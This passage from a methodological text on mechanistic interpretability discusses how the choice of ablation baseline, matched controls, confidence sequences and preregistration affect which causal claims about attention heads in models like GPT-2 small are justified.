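| Replacement for the head's output | Fall on plural sentences | Fall on singular sentences | Claim the result would support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 3.0 | −1.0 | The head's whole output favours "are" on both kinds of sentence |
| Its mean over general text | 2.4 | −0.4 | The head favours "are" more on these sentences than it does on average in general text |
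| Its mean over the task's sentences | 1.0 | 1.0 | The head's output varies between these sentences in a way that helps the model choose the right verb |
| Its value on the same sentence with the other form of the noun | 2.0 | 2.0 | The head's output changes with the noun's number, and this change affects the choice of verb |

All eight numbers follow from how much the head raises the logit of "are" relative to that of "is". The increase is 3.0 on plural sentences and 1.0 on singular ones, so it averages 2.0 over the task. Over general text it averages 0.6. The head therefore always favours "are", and the noun's number only affects how strongly.

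Suppose a researcher wants to know what a head contributes because the noun is plural rather than singular. The baseline for "The keys on the table" is then the head's value on "The key on the table". Zeroing the head also removes the push towards "are" that it gives on every sentence. If she tested only plural sentences, zeroing would have the largest effect, but this wouldn't show that the head carries information about number. A head that added 3.0 towards "are" on both singular and plural sentences would give the same result when zeroed on plural ones, even though its output doesn't depend on number. Replacing that head's output with its value for the singular noun would change nothing.

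Replacing the head's value with its mean over the task's sentences has half the effect of changing the noun's form, because the mean lies halfway between the plural and singular values. This replacement also removes everything else that varies between the sentences, such as which noun they contain. To check whether the noun itself matters, she could replace the head's value on "The keys on the table" with its value on "The lamps on the table", which is also plural. If the head carries only grammatical number, the lead should hardly change.

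Averaging over singular and plural sentences would hide most of these differences. The average fall is 1.0 with the zero, general-text mean and task mean baselines, because the constant push towards "are" helps on plural sentences and hurts equally on singular ones. A reader who saw only the averages might think these three baselines were interchangeable, even though zeroing the head improves the model on half of the sentences.

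None of the four results would support the claim that the model stores grammatical number in this head. With the head fixed at zero, the model still prefers "are" on plural sentences by 1.0 and "is" on singular ones by 5.0, so other components must also carry information about number. The claim also covers uses of number that the tests didn't include, such as choosing between "it" and "they". Joshi and colleagues list both mistakes among the common gaps between evidence and claims: treating a component that matters as the only one, and generalizing from the tested prompts. The results would justify the narrower claim that, on sentences of this form, giving the head its value for the other form of the noun lowers the correct verb's lead by 2.0.

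### When two baselines disagree

On singular sentences, zeroing the head's output raises the correct verb's lead by 1.0, while replacing it with the head's output for a plural noun lowers the lead by 2.0. These results don't contradict each other, because they compare the head's output with different baselines.

Disagreement between baselines does weaken a claim if they are all meant to test the same contrast. To compare plural with singular, the researcher could use as the baseline for a plural sentence the head's value on the matching singular sentence, its value on a sentence with a different singular noun, or its average over all the singular sentences. If the lead falls by 2.0, 1.9 and 2.0, the results together support her claim about grammatical number more strongly than any one would alone. If it falls by 2.0, 0.3 and 0.2, the head may respond to something specific to the matching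 pairs, and she should narrow the claim to those pairs or withdraw it.

Sarpong and Commey suggest a short protocol for investigating disagreements between attribution methods. The steps are to check that both methods explain the same output and use the same features, compare their value functions and baselines, and measure the approximation error in each. The methods count as disagreeing in substance only if all of these match. This correctly rules out a difference between the results of zeroing and of changing the noun's form. However, it would also rule out a difference between the results for two singular nouns, because they are different baselines, even though a claim about singular nouns should hold for both.

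Before seeing the results, researchers should decide which baselines are suited to the same question. Afterwards, it is too easy to dismiss a baseline that gives an inconvenient result by deciding that it was suited to a different question.

### Matched controls

A matched control repeats the intervention on comparable components that the claim isn't about. If most heads lower the lead by 2.0 when she changes the noun's form, a drop of 2.0 from one head is not evidence that it has a special role.

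In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Juli Huang ran controls of this kind on GPT-2 small. The model read four words, a full stop and the first three words again, and had to predict the fourth. Huang zeroed each of the 144 heads on 100 sequences, selected the five with the largest effects, and tested those on 100 new sequences. On the new sequences, zeroing one of the five heads lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 on average. The average was 0.029 for 1,000 random sets of five heads, and 0.051 for 1,000 sets matched by layer. None of these 2,000 sets had as large an effect as the selected five.

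Huang also used addition problems to test whether the effect was specific to copying. GPT-2 small answered none of them correctly, so its accuracy couldn't fall, but the log-probability of the right answer could. The selected heads' effect on copying exceeded their effect on addition by 0.139. Random sets of heads showed a difference at least that large about 8 per cent of the time, and 27 per cent of the time in a larger rerun. Huang therefore concludes that the selected heads have a real effect on copying, but not that the effect is specific to copying.

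These controls can't justify the choice of zero, because Huang zeroed the control heads too. They show that the five heads stand out under zeroing, but that could be because the heads carry information about the sequence or because later layers rely on their average output. Four of the five are in the first two layers, so almost all of the model's layers can use their output. Matching by layer accounts for the heads' position but not for the size of their average output. Huang acknowledges that exact zeros are off-distribution and that mean and resample ablation would be natural checks, but did not run them.

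In the grammatical-number study, a head that added 3.0 to the lead on every sentence would pass such a control, even though it carried no information about number. Zeroing it would lower the lead on plural sentences by 3.0, far more than zeroing a typical head. The researcher should therefore choose the baseline first and then use the same kind of replacement for the control heads.

### Making the baseline part of the quantity

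Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, writes the result of an intervention experiment as an average over two distributions, both of which the researcher has to specify:

$$\theta = \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mathcal{D},\; I \sim \Pi}\big[\,Y(X, I)\,\big].$$

$\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of inputs, $\Pi$ is the distribution of interventions, and $Y$ is a score between 0 and 1. Changing either distribution changes the quantity. One of Asiaee's experiments reduced a layer of a digit classifier from 512 units to 256 and tested how often the reduced and original networks agreed when units received their values from another image. They agreed 99.0 per cent of the time when each unit's value was replaced with probability 0.1, and 68.9 per cent of the time when the probability was 0.5.

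For activation patching, the input $X$ is a pair of clean and corrupted prompts, so when the researcher specifies $\mathcal{D}$, she has to say how she makes the corrupted ones. The intervention $I$ is the set of components to restore, and the score is the normalised patching effect, clipped to $[0, 1]$.

Asiaee's second aim is to report how uncertain the average is. An ordinary 95 per cent confidence interval assumes that the researcher fixed the number of prompts in advance. If she checks after every hundred prompts and stops when the result looks good, the interval is too optimistic. Asiaee instead uses confidence sequences, which contain the true value at every sample size at once with 95 per cent probability. The simplest version extends on either side of the estimate by

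$$b_n = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta_n)}{2n}}, \qquad \delta_n = \frac{6 \times 0.05}{\pi^2 n^2},$$

after $n$ prompts. The error probabilities $\delta_n$ add up to 0.05 over all possible values of $n$, which is why she can stop whenever she likes. With 2,000 prompts, $b_n$ is about 0.07. A second version also uses the spread of the scores and reduces this to about 0.005 in the GPT-2 experiment.

That experiment restored circuits of 3 to 13 heads in GPT-2 small on the indirect object identification task. The last two columns give the number of prompts after which the narrower confidence sequence lay entirely above each threshold:

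| Heads restored | Estimated recovery | Prompts to confirm at least 0.90 | Prompts to confirm at least 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.964 | 110 | 840 |
| 7 | 0.959 | 118 | 1,545 |
| 9 | 0.970 | 104 | 413 |
| 11 | 0.971 | 104 | 369 |
| 13 | 0.972 | 102 | 357 |

The three heads are name mover heads, which act late and use the results of earlier computation, so the high recoveries don't show that these heads perform most of the task. Limiting the scores to between 0 and 1 also hides some failures. A circuit that recovered 1.5 times the difference on every prompt would get a perfect score, even though it wouldn't match the model on any of them.

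Asiaee lists different corruption baselines among the settings for a sensitivity test, but the reported results vary only the replacement probability and the measure of disagreement. They don't show whether 0.972 would hold with other corrupted prompts. Asiaee says that the method certifies an estimate for a given measure and distribution, but doesn't show that either captures the mechanism of interest. The method makes the chosen comparison explicit and measures it accurately, but the researcher still has to justify the choice.

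### What to report

For attributions, Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist:

| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| R1 | The model, its training data and the output to be explained |
| R2 | What counts as a feature, and how the scores are grouped and displayed |
| R3 | The baseline or reference distribution |
| R4 | The value function, or the distribution of perturbations |
| R5 | The path and number of steps, or the method of sampling subsets of features |
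| R6 | Which axioms the method satisfies and which it doesn't |
| R7 | Sample sizes, random seeds and approximation error |
| R8 | Whether the scores change when the model's weights or training labels are randomised |
| R9 | At least one measure of faithfulness and one of stability |
| R10 | Known problems that are likely to affect this use |

R3 requires the specific values, such as the amount of blur for a blurred image, or the source and number of samples for a reference distribution. R4 requires stating whether the value function is single-baseline, interventional or conditional.

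Sarpong and Commey show that a baseline report can be short. For a model of loan defaults, they state that the baseline is 1,000 samples from the training data and that the value function is interventional. For an image classifier, the baseline is the photograph with a Gaussian blur of 30 pixels.

Neither example includes a reason for its baseline, and the checklist has no item for one. The baseline in the loan example wouldn't explain a refusal, but an author could complete all ten items without noticing. Adding the question in its "rather than" form and a sentence on why the baseline fits it would fix this. Authors who use a deletion test for R9 should also report its fill, because the test may favour attributions whose baseline matches that fill.

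Sarpong and Commey offer the checklist to authors and reviewers as a proposal, "not as a community-ratified standard". They exclude research on circuits because a circuit doesn't give a score to each input feature, but R3 and R4 are easy to adapt to that research. For the grammatical-number study, the entry could read: "For 500 sentence pairs, we replaced the head's output at the last position with its value on the same sentence containing the other form of the noun. We made the replacement before the output matrix mixed the heads, and let the model compute all other activations." Another researcher could repeat the intervention from that description, but not from "we ablated the head".

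### Choosing in advance

Testing all 144 heads of GPT-2 small on 500 prompts takes 72,000 runs for each baseline, which is practical for a small model but not for a very large one. Searching with the baseline that fits the question, then trying the alternatives only on the heads named in the claim, needs fewer runs.

More baselines also produce more results to choose from. If a head has no real effect and each of four tests has an independent 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1 - 0.95^4$, or about 19 per cent. A statistical correction can deal with false alarms, but it can't prevent a researcher from choosing which real effects to report. All eight numbers in the grammatical-number table are real effects, and someone who wanted an impressive result could report only the 3.0.

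Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured how much the result of a circuit search depends on the researcher's choices. The study searched for indirect object identification circuits in GPT-2 small, varying seven choices in combination, including the ablation, the corrupted prompts and the output measure. Mahale then summarised each circuit in a short statement, like one a company might file under the European Union's AI Act, giving the circuit's rough size and the layers where most of it lies. Two combinations chosen at random from the 7,561 that produced a circuit led to different statements 73.2 per cent of the time. The most common statement placed a large circuit in the early layers, and the next most common placed a small one in the late layers.

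This figure overstates the problem because some of the settings measure different things. For example, one measure tests what happens without the circuit, while another tests what the circuit can do alone. When Mahale left size out of the statements and compared only circuits with the same number of edges, the disagreement fell to 27.1 per cent, compared with 38.2 per cent for random circuits. But fixing the ablation alone reduced it only from 73.2 to 70.1 per cent. A researcher who commits to a baseline but leaves the other settings open therefore keeps most of her freedom, at least on this model and task.

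A researcher can limit her freedom to choose a baseline after seeing the results by writing a plan before the main experiment. The plan should state the question, the main baseline, the alternative baselines that address the same question, the output measure, and the result that would count against her claim. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) argues that such a plan prevents researchers from quietly trying analyses until one works, while still allowing exploratory analyses if they are labelled. The argument applies equally to interpretability, where repeating an analysis also takes little effort.

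Such a plan is also easy to fake when experiments run quickly. Huang's analysis of GPT-2 small took 199 seconds on a single processor, so a researcher could try every baseline and register the best one on the same day. The plan provides better protection if the main test uses prompts or a model that they couldn't have tried beforehand, or if somebody else runs the test.

Fixing the baseline too early is also risky, because the researcher may not yet know that her paired prompts differ in length or that the corruption is too weak to change the answer. A small pilot can reveal such problems before she commits. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026), a study of automatically generated explanations of neurons, used this approach. After a pilot on 40 neurons, the researchers wrote down three possible outcomes for an extension to 400 and ruled out later exclusions or changes to how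 they pooled the data. They marked some later analyses as post hoc. A researcher who finds a better baseline after her main experiment can likewise mark the new analysis as post hoc, report it alongside the planned result, and test the new baseline on fresh prompts.
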